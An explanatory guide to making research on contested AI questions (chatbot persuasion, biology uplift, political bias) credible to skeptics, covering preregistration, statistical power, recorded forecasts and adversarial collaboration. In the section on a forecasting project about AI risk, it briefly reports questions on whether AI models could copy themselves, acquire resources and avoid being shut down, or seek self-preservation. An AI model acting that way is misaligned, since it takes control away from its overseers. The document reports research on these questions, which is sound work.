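# How to make research on politically charged AI questions credible to skeptics

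## Why skeptics reject findings about AI, and what a study can change

Some factual questions about artificial intelligence (AI) can be tested by experiment, yet people still divide over them by party or camp. Three have become especially contentious: whether conversations with chatbots change how people vote, whether chatbots help untrained people do dangerous biology, and whether chatbots' answers lean to the political left or right. Researchers have run experiments on all three, but the people it is most important to convince often reject the findings, sometimes for good reasons.

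A *persuasion effect* is the average change in attitude or behaviour that a message or conversation causes, compared with a group that did not receive it. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. The *political bias* of a model (the trained system behind a chatbot) is a systematic tilt in its answers towards one side, by some stated measure. A *skeptic* is anyone who doubts a finding, whatever their politics, including people who think a study understates a danger.

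### Who doubts what

Published experiments on AI persuasion tend to give cause for alarm. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which tested warnings to chatbot users, cites increasing evidence that conversations with chatbots can be highly persuasive. Two other papers state their findings in their titles: *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026).

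Some of the most prominent skeptics are fellow academics. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that commentators had overestimated AI's influence on the outcomes. A shorter version of their argument, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, gives the difficulty of mass persuasion as one reason. In Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon questioned the experiments themselves because researchers had paid participants to talk to the models, whereas real campaigns must compete for attention. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), an experiment in the US and the UK, found that people think badly of AI-run campaign outreach once they know about it, which may limit how many engage with it at all. Skeptics could equally argue that this evidence understates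 AI's influence, because one paid conversation is little exposure compared with asking a chatbot for advice every day, and the chatbots of 2024 were far weaker than those of 2026.

Biosecurity experts disagree about how much inexperience protects against biological weapons. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that analysts exaggerate the threat because they overlook tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and cannot write down. She cites a plant in Kazakhstan that had samples and extensive protocols for a Soviet anthrax weapon, but still needed five years and a visit from the weapon's designers to produce it. In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak safeguard because novices can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks.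 If a trial finds little uplift from AI, people who share Ouagrham-Gormley's view will see it as confirmation, while those who agree with Jia, Bostock and Mak will see it as false reassurance.

Political bias is the AI question most directly tied to party. In the United States, it is mainly conservatives who complain that chatbots lean left, and in July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal agencies. People on the left have complained that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, leans right. When a study reports that a model leans left, some skeptics reply that the questionnaire caused the result, or that the model gave accurate answers that one party dislikes. Others think the study missed most of the problem, because bias in everyday use may be in what a model leaves out or declines to write.

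### What a study can change

A skeptic who reads a sound study might accept its result, change a broader belief that the result bears on, or change their mind about policy. A large biology trial helps show how these differ. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading chatbots. The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with chatbots finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

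Accepting the result means agreeing that this is what happened to those participants with the chatbots of mid-2025. On the wider question of how much AI raises the risk of a biological attack, the trial is one piece of evidence among many. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the result surprised most experts and that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' forecasts of biological risk converged after they saw the result. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the convergence came from the trial. They expected that even if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

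Policy preferences depend on more than research findings. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the largest companies, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote, and added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Someone could accept the results of every uplift trial and still agree with his objections.

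So a reasonable goal for a study is to have its result accepted, even by people who dislike it. A study can also aim to shift the wider belief proportionately, if the researchers say beforehand how much the result should matter. They should not promise that it will settle policy, because presenting a study as the case for a law gives the law's opponents a reason to dispute the data.

### Five grounds for doubt

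Skeptics who reject a result doubt one or more of five things, and a remedy for one of them does little for the others.

| What the skeptic doubts | A typical objection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | "Paid volunteers in a chat window are not voters." | Adversarial collaboration: researchers who predict different results design and run the study together |
| The analysis | "They ran many tests and kept the one that worked." | Preregistration: a dated public record of hypotheses and methods, filed before anyone sees the data. Many-analyst study: independent teams answer one question from the same data |
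| Selective publication | "The studies that found nothing stayed in a drawer." | Registered report: a journal accepts the article on its question and method, before results exist |
| The researchers' interests | "Whoever paid for this gains from the answer." | Arbiter: a neutral person, trusted by both sides, settles design disputes and may run the analysis |
| The interpretation | "The numbers are right and the conclusion does not follow." | Both sides write down in advance what each possible result would mean |

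Simon and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley both doubt the measure. Simon complains about paid participants, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that a biological agent is not yet a weapon and that studies of the early stages leave out most of the difficulty. Better statistics won't resolve either objection. Before anyone collects data, the two sides have to agree on what to count, especially the *primary outcome*, the one measure on which the main conclusion rests.

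### Chance and choice in the analysis

Understanding doubts about the analysis takes some statistics, which the biology trial's numbers can illustrate. The 76 people with only the internet were the *control group*. Without them, nobody could tell how many of the 77 given chatbots would have finished anyway. Chance decided who got the chatbots, so the groups should otherwise have been alike on average.

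Chance can still produce a difference between two groups. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the treatment does nothing. Hong and colleagues tested for a benefit from AI and got a p-value of 0.759, so useless chatbots would produce a result at least this favourable about three times in four. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. Readers often mistake the p-value for the probability that the treatment does nothing, but even a high p-value does not prove that there is no effect.

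A *confidence interval* is more informative because it gives the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. People with chatbots finished at 0.79 times the rate of the control group, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data were therefore compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

An interval that wide is a sign of low *statistical power*, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that low completion rates limited their power. By a rough calculation, if chatbots had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have had less than a four in ten chance of finding a significant result.

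All this assumes that the team ran one test, but a study involves many defensible choices that can change its result. Methodologists call these choices *researcher degrees of freedom*. Suppose a team tests whether AI models can persuade people. It could measure participants' opinions, voting intentions or donations, use any of four models, and either keep everyone in the analysis or drop people who failed an attention check. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible tests. If none of the models persuades anyone, each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive, a significant result where no effect exists. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive across all 24 would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Real tests overlap (dropping a few inattentive people barely changes the data), so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

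Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the results can change a study's main finding without cheating. In the biology trial, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded at growing cells, one of the individual tasks, against 55.3% of the comparison group (p = 0.059, just short of significance). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Both ways of counting are respectable. A team free to pick its outcome and exclusion rule afterwards could have announced that AI significantly helps novices in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had preregistered completion of the core tasks as their primary outcome, so they led with that result, which showed no significant difference.

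### How often published findings hold

A reader of one study cannot see the studies that nobody published. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, estimated that 2,747 of 3,066 claims in 200 papers, or 89.6%, were statistically significant. Researchers' hunches are not right that often, so negative results must be going missing because of choices made by journals or researchers.

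A project published in *Nature* in April 2026 set out mainly to learn how often published findings hold when other people repeat the work. It covered 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. The median repeat had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Even so, the repeats produced a statistically significant result in the original direction for only 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%). Counted by paper, the rate was 49.3% (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). The median correlation, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats. In political science, the field closest to persuasion research, about half of just 15 papers held up, and the median correlation fell from 0.16 to 0.05.

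The "about half" figure depends on how success is measured, and thirteen measures gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Some decline was also inevitable, because the project repeated only positive results, and a lucky overestimate is more likely to reach statistical significance than an unlucky underestimate. A failed repeat does not prove the original wrong, and a successful one can reproduce the same faulty measure. The papers predate today's chatbots, and the sample left out claims of no effect, so the rates do not apply to the biology trial's main result. Still, the record supports a skeptic who gives a new, unrepeated positive finding roughly even odds, though they should give the same odds to findings they like.

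### Motives and readings

Suspicion of motives ran through the American argument over AI in late 2026. Sacks's phrase was both a point about costs and an accusation about why Anthropic warns of danger. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had suggested in September that the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which set off a new push for AI rules, was "orchestrated". "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

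This suspicion also appears on the left. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but does not want it to come from Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), which the left-wing site Portside republished from a public-health newsletter, Katelyn Jetelina asked whether the warnings were a ploy to promote AI before a stock-market listing. She thought the truth was probably somewhere in the middle.

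Skeptics can see self-interest in whatever a company-linked study finds, because evidence of danger looks like an argument for rules that only large firms can afford, and a finding of no danger looks like a justification for selling the product. Independent funding is hard to get. METR put the cost of the biology trial at $1.9 million and suggested that pooled contributions from AI companies, or government institutes, could pay for more. Non-profits also face suspicion. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that advocacy groups' incentives push them towards worst cases. Whether researchers' own politics biases their results is disputed.

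Even readers who trust the team can disagree about what a result means. In the biology trial, chatbots did not significantly help novices finish, but there were signs that they helped along the way. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, though this estimate carries less weight because they devised the analysis after the data were in. About 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image, so more practised users might have gained more. METR's writer, who helped to run the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effects of AI outside them. He also found it very useful that forecasters had recorded their predictions, because the team then had a fixed point of comparison for the result.

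## Agreeing on the question and recording predictions before the data

A recorded prediction is only useful if everyone agrees on what it predicts, and "AI is dangerously persuasive" is too vague for that. Two people could accept every number in a persuasion study and still disagree about the claim, because one counts any shift in opinion as dangerous and the other means something like a stolen election. They need to replace the claim with a specific quantity to measure before they argue about data.

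### From a slogan to a quantity

The quantity needs a population, a comparison and an outcome, along with an exact description of the treatment. A good test is whether the two sides can write it as one sentence with a blank for the number. An invented example:

> Talking for ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for a candidate, instead of with the same chatbot about cooking, raises the share of registered US voters who intend to vote for that candidate by ___ percentage points, measured a week later.

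Changing any part of the sentence changes the question. The comparison with cooking shows whether the chatbot persuades at all. A comparison with a campaign leaflet would show whether chatbots add anything to what campaigns already do, and a skeptic who thinks AI does the same job as a leaflet at a higher price will care only about that comparison. Asking people straight after the conversation would probably show a larger effect, but it would be a less useful guide to election day.

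The outcome needs to be defined in enough detail that a stranger could judge whether it happened. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues counted participants as able to grow cells only if they carried human cells through three consecutive rounds of growth with more than 85% of the cells alive.

### The smallest effect that would matter

The two sides should agree beforehand on how big an effect has to be to matter. A large enough study can find a statistically significant shift of a tenth of a point, and without that agreement, the proponent and the skeptic will disagree, with reason, about whether the shift is proof or trivial.

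One way to agree on how large an effect would matter is to work back from the harm. Suppose both sides accept that moving a candidate's overall vote share by 0.2 points could decide a close race. If a campaign could get one voter in ten to have the conversation, the effect on those voters would have to be 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 points. If it could reach only one in a hundred, the effect would have to be 20 points. Someone who doubts, as Felix Simon does, that unpaid voters would talk to a political chatbot will favour the 20-point figure. The two sides then disagree about reach, which the experiment does not measure, and it is better to learn that before spending the money. They could add a second measure, such as how many voters accept an unpaid invitation to chat, or agree that the study covers only the people a campaign manages to reach.

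In biology, METR's writer gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find, but doesn't propose it as a threshold. By a rough calculation, a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would have about a four in five chance of detecting an uplift that large. METR's writer also urges AI companies to think ahead about which results should trigger new safeguards. A company that did so would essentially be naming its smallest effect that matters.

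The threshold also determines how big the study must be. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side. In the voting example, a standard error of 1 point takes roughly 5,000 people in each group. If such a study found a shift of 0.5 points, the interval would run from about −1.5 to 2.5, so it would not rule out the 2 points that both sides said would matter. Ruling them out would take a standard error of about 0.75, or nearly 9,000 people per group. (Asking people how they intend to vote before the conversation as well, and adjusting for the answer, would reduce these numbers considerably.)

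### What each result should do to each side's beliefs

Each side then writes down the number it expects, because people are bad at remembering what they believed before they knew the answer. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* quotes the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt, who complain that researchers usually judge how new a finding is after seeing it, when hindsight has made it look obvious. Vivalt adds in The Conversation that a result that surprises experts is informative. It may point to a fault in the design or, if the study was sound and others can repeat it, to a mistake in what everyone believed.

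Suppose the skeptic predicts a shift of 0.5 points and the proponent predicts 4. The study has a standard error of 1 and finds a shift of 3. How far this should move the skeptic depends on how likely that result was under one prediction compared with the other.

Chance errors in a large study follow a bell curve, whose height *d* standard errors from the centre is proportional to e^(−d²/2). The result is 1 standard error below the proponent's prediction, which gives e^(−0.5) = 0.607, and 2.5 standard errors above the skeptic's, which gives e^(−3.125) = 0.044. Dividing 0.607 by 0.044 shows that the result was about 14 times as likely if the proponent was right as if the skeptic was. Statisticians call this number the *likelihood ratio*.

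How much the skeptic should now believe the proponent also depends on what they believed before the study. Suppose they put the odds at 10 to 1 against the proponent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio: 1/10 × 14 = 1.4. The odds are now 1.4 to 1 in the proponent's favor, so the skeptic's probability that the proponent is right should rise from 9% to 58%, which still leaves plenty of room for doubt.

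Both sides can do this calculation for every plausible result before the study begins. In the table below, the proponent starts at 3 to 1 in favour of their own prediction. The last two columns give the odds that the proponent is right.

| Result | Prediction it favours | Skeptic's new odds | Proponent's new odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Skeptic's, by 79 to 1 | 790 to 1 against | 26 to 1 against |
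| 2 points | Skeptic's, by 2.4 to 1 | 24 to 1 against | 1.25 to 1 in favour |
| 3 points | Proponent's, by 14 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 in favour | 41 to 1 in favour |
| 4 points | Proponent's, by 457 to 1 | 46 to 1 in favour | 1,400 to 1 in favour |

A result of 2 would leave the two sides disagreeing, so if they think that result is likely, they should pay for a larger study. A result of 3 would move the skeptic towards the proponent's prediction, but it would not show that the effect is big enough to matter, because the interval (about 1 to 5) includes values below the threshold of 2.

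The largest ratios assume that one of the two predictions is exactly right, so they shouldn't be taken literally. If each side treats its number as the middle of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the ratio for a result of 3 falls from 14 to just under 4. It therefore makes sense to ask each side for a range as well as a best guess. Someone who predicts "anywhere from 0 to 10" deserves little credit for being right, because almost any plausible result would fall in that range.

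Doubt about the measure also weakens the update, and it is harder to overcome. Suppose the skeptic sees a 20% chance that the set-up is faulty and would point to a shift of 4, as the proponent predicts, whoever is right, perhaps because paid participants tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. A result of 3 is 1 standard error from 4, so its likelihood under the faulty set-up is again 0.607. If the skeptic is right about persuasion, the likelihood of the result is therefore 0.8 × 0.044 + 0.2 × 0.607 = 0.157. The ratio drops to 0.607 ÷ 0.157, or about 3.9, and the skeptic still thinks the proponent is wrong, at about 2.6 to 1. Adding participants barely helps, because as long as the 20% doubt remains, the ratio cannot rise above 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. A team with money to spare may do better to spend it on measuring an outcome the skeptic trusts, such as official records of who voted, than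 on recruiting more people.

### Predictions of the biology trial

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the biology trial, had the Forecasting Research Institute collect predictions before the results were in. The institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices in each trial group would finish the three core tasks.

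| | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, but with so few people the differences were not statistically significant.

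The virologists and superforecasters disagreed about how well beginners manage without chatbots, but they hardly differed on how much chatbots would help. The virologists' medians imply that AI would add about 10 points, and the superforecasters' about 8. METR's writer says that the baseline without AI had been a major point of disagreement and that the trial helped to establish it. Forecasts of only the improvement from AI would have missed this disagreement.

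The institute also asked how the results would change respondents' estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median initial estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of respondents ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The median rose to 0.7% when respondents assumed that a future trial would find 25% of the chatbot group succeeding against 5% of the internet group, and to 1.3% when they assumed that half of the participants would succeed. Superforecasters and both kinds of expert all raised their estimates as the assumed success rate went up, so they at least agreed that a higher success rate would imply a greater risk.

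Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the trial's real result. Of these, 26 had lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 had kept it and nine had raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Someone who thinks the trial has little bearing on outbreaks has no reason to change their estimate, so it would be unfair to call the 30 stubborn. The 15 respondents who had predicted the trial best had the least cause for surprise, yet six of them lowered their estimates, the same 40% as in the whole sample. This hints that something besides surprise influenced the estimates, such as seeing other people's forecasts, but 15 people are too few to be sure.

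To find out whether people update their forecasts as they said they would, researchers have to ask the same people again once the condition is met. In an earlier survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median forecast from 46 experts was a 0.3% annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most respondents expected that to happen after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Yet the median in the later laboratory survey, for a similar outbreak, was again 0.3%. The respondents and definitions differed between the two surveys, so this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone failed to update as they said they would.

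### How well people predict study results

The virologists' poor performance fits a wider pattern. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated the treatments' effects, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the relevant field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

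A team should collect many forecasts and report the average, rather than rely on one eminent advocate for each side, and should give no extra weight to the forecasters who sound most confident. The average will probably still be too high. DellaVigna and Vivalt show how to shrink forecasts to correct for this, and how to use the corrected forecasts to design experiments with more statistical power. Researchers can post a study on the Social Science Prediction Platform instead of recruiting forecasters themselves. The forecasts in the analysis came from more than 4,700 people on that platform.

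Forecasts of AI's abilities have erred in the opposite direction. A 2022 tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity, including how fast AI would advance. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the results that AI later achieved an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A team might reasonably expect its forecasters to overrate what today's chatbots do for people and underrate what next year's chatbots can do, so each prediction should name the models it covers.

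### A search for questions that would move both sides

The biology forecasters were predicting the results of a study that someone else had designed. In April and May 2023 the institute tried something harder. It asked two opposed camps to find questions whose answers would bring them closer to agreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

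Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other camp. On each call, both had to summarise the other's view before suggesting questions. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The team turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and chose four for forecasts of about an hour. Nearly all the questions would have an answer by 2030.

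For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe given a "yes". The team used these and each participant's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe to calculate the chance given a "no", and then how far apart each pair of opponents could expect to be once they knew the answer.

The best question for closing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical concerned participant at 22.9% and a typical skeptic at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 points. A "yes" would move them to 30.5% and 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. A "no" would move them to 19.4% and just under 0.2%, narrowing it to about 19. They thought a "no" was much more likely, so on average they could expect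 the gap to shrink by about 1 point, mostly because the concerned participant would become less worried after a "no".

The best question had so little effect partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because a greater chance would by itself push their present estimate above 0.1%. An answer in 2030 also leaves 70 years of the forecast period remaining. Finally, the camps were waiting for different evidence. Skeptics wanted to see progress in lethal technology or an AI visibly seeking power, while the concerned group cared more about research on controlling AI.

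Each camp's most informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds. If three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median skeptic's would not change. A team that wants to persuade both camps therefore needs people each camp already trusts.

Some of the other questions failed because of their wording. Both camps thought it mattered whether AI systems would tend to seek resources and self-preservation whatever their goals. But a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this did not shift the median person's view in either camp. One participant called their forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended entirely on who judged the papers.

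By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20% and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited outside events, namely how governments and the public were responding to AI. Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement, because each camp could state the other's best arguments in terms close to the other's own.

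### When recorded predictions fail

Much of that disagreement was about the distant future. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping events in 2045, while the median skeptic expected it in 2450. The two camps gave fairly similar odds of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% among the concerned and 30% among the skeptics. A study completed within a few years can't settle a dispute over timing on that scale.

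The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation in the 2022 tournament between accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and beliefs about long-run risk. So the two sides also can't settle their disagreement by trusting whoever forecasts the near future better. More questions from the tournament will have answers in 2030, which may change this result.

Recording predictions can't settle disputes about values either, because people with different values may expect the same result. Two people can both expect a shift of 3 points and disagree about whether a chatbot that wins votes is a threat to democracy or an efficient campaigner. They can also predict the same answers from a model and disagree about whether political neutrality means treating both parties alike or following the evidence. Writing the predictions down at least exposes such a dispute, because both sides can see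 that they gave the same number and don't need the experiment.

Insisting that everyone make a prediction can lead researchers to choose a test that is peripheral to every side's theory. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns of this problem. Persuasion researchers could make the same mistake by agreeing to test an easily measured attitude towards some minor policy when their disagreement is about elections. It may be better to run two tests, each central to one side's case, and let the other side say that it has no firm view.

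A prediction also commits only the person who made it. Superforecasters are easy to recruit and used to changing their minds, but when they do, a hostile politician or a rival laboratory has no reason to do the same. The forecasts that matter most come from people other skeptics listen to, and those people are unlikely to commit in advance to a study they didn't help design.

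## Designing the study with opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents run a study together and publish it under all their names. Preregistration, in which a team files its methods in advance, doesn't stop the team from picking a measure that suits its theory, and *Keep your enemies close* argues that the usual rules of open science can't prevent this. An opponent will object to a slanted measure while there is still time to change it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Adversarial Collaboration* (2021) that opponents who helped design an experiment also can't so easily blame the design afterwards.

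In 1988, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez published what seems to be the first example of this method in psychology, with Edwin Locke as mediator. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later came up with the idea independently and named it. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented the method as new in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), but after Locke wrote to them, they printed an *Erratum* (2001) with an apology.

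One of Kahneman's last collaborations concerned money and happiness. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Their data were more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey with yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt sad for much of the previous day. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that average happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000, by about the same amount each time income doubled. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, 1.7 million times in all, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale. Kahneman and Killingsworth then agreed to find out together how both results could be right.

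### Choosing the opponents and the arbiter

The opponent should be someone other skeptics would choose to represent them. Kahneman and Killingsworth qualified because each had published one of the two conflicting results. For a study of AI persuasion, Felix Simon would be a credible opponent because he has criticised such experiments in print, but a colleague with a few reservations would not. The simplest check is to ask several critics whom they would trust in the role.

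Temperament also matters. SIOP's *It Was Science at Its Best*, an organisational psychology society's account of the 1988 collaboration, lists willingness to admit error and not disliking the other side among the conditions for success. But the most agreeable critic may not be the one other critics listen to. A team that has to choose should probably accept some friction, because the main purpose of the collaboration is to be credible to skeptics.

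Kahneman could not speak even for his former co-author, Deaton, who took no part in the happiness collaboration. The paper includes a note that readers should not assume Deaton endorses it.

The two sides also need an arbiter. Kahneman and Killingsworth asked Barbara Mellers, who had done the same job for Kahneman in 2001. She knew the role, though a suspicious reader might have preferred someone with no history with either man. Arbiters interviewed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) described pausing heated meetings and moving the two sides into separate email threads. One kept herself from knowing which condition each participant was in until she had analysed the data and written up the results.

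### The written agreement

Before the two sides write anything down, they need to check that they disagree. In *Generative Adversarial Collaborations*, Blohm, Peters and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of 15 teams of neuroscientists and found that some controversies largely disappeared once people noticed they were using a word in different ways. Kahneman and Killingsworth established that they had both tried to measure the same thing, that both findings were sound and that Killingsworth's scale was more sensitive. The remaining puzzle was how a plateau and a steady rise could exist in the same population.

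Mellers and colleagues published a protocol based on their own difficulties. Its main clauses make a good template.

| Clause | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Each side names results that would change its mind and says how it would interpret unwelcome ones. The arbiter keeps the record. | People misremember what they predicted |
| Each side may propose one further experiment after the first. | People notice flaws in a test once they dislike the result |
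| The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other withdraws. | The losing side could block publication |
| Everyone signs one article, with separate discussions of a fixed length if they still disagree. | The argument could swamp the findings |
| Everyone accepts deadlines for the experiments and the writing. | Delay breeds discord |
| The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish. | The sides could quarrel over the journal |

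The clause about further experiments came from Kahneman's experience. His Edge lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* describes a series of experiments that he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, ran to settle a disagreement about attention. He would get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When the experiment produced that result, as he expected, she would find a reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. When she designed a test of his view, he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit" of knowing the result.

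His explanation is that people normally reason forwards, from a theory to its predictions. Before the experiment, they struggle to think of an extra assumption that would let their theory survive an unfavourable result, so they provisionally concede that such a result would count against it. Once they have the result, they can work backwards to the assumption they need, and they sincerely believe their only mistake was accepting the test. A further experiment lets them check the new assumption, and a limit on the number of experiments stops the process from going on indefinitely.

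In a study designed with opponents, the promise to publish the results whichever side they support is the commitment most likely to impress outsiders. The Adversarial Collaboration Project, which supports researchers with clashing views, makes it one of three commitments, alongside describing the other side's position fairly and designing a test that both sides agree could change their minds. A journal can still reject a dull result, but a registered report would prevent that. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, Clark (2022) advises preregistering the plan once both sides have agreed on it.

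### The joint test

Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, used Killingsworth's existing phone reports to test their suspicion that the plateau existed only among unhappy people. They first worked out where it should appear. Kahneman and Deaton's data had levelled off at or below $90,000, equivalent to about $97,000 after inflation by the time of the later study, so the two sides compared incomes below and above $100,000.

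*Quantile regression* tracks a chosen point in the distribution, such as the 15th percentile (the score that 15% of people at a given income fall below), rather than the average, which ordinary regression tracks. The slopes below show how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income.

| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
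| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Happiness at the 15th percentile rose with income up to $100,000 and then abruptly flattened (p = 0.0002 for the change in slope). At the 35th percentile, the slope barely changed. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it (p = 0.023), which neither side had anticipated. The bends at the top and bottom roughly cancelled out in the average, leaving Killingsworth's steady rise.

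Each side had made a mistake that it might never have found alone. The Gallup questions could not separate contented people from very happy ones, because most people on high incomes gave the happiest possible answers. Kahneman and Deaton had therefore measured unhappiness while calling it happiness. Killingsworth had looked only at averages. Kahneman conceded more, because Killingsworth's claim about average happiness held, while the plateau turned out to apply only to the unhappiest 15% to 20% of people rather than the whole population. The dispute was over a small effect, since people on $250,000 were only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than people on $15,000.

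The procedure was looser than the 2001 protocol. Killingsworth, one of the adversaries, analysed the data himself, and the team says it had the central idea early but developed the details over many versions. Someone worried about researcher degrees of freedom could reasonably object to that, but the team posted the individual-level data, so anyone can redo the analysis.

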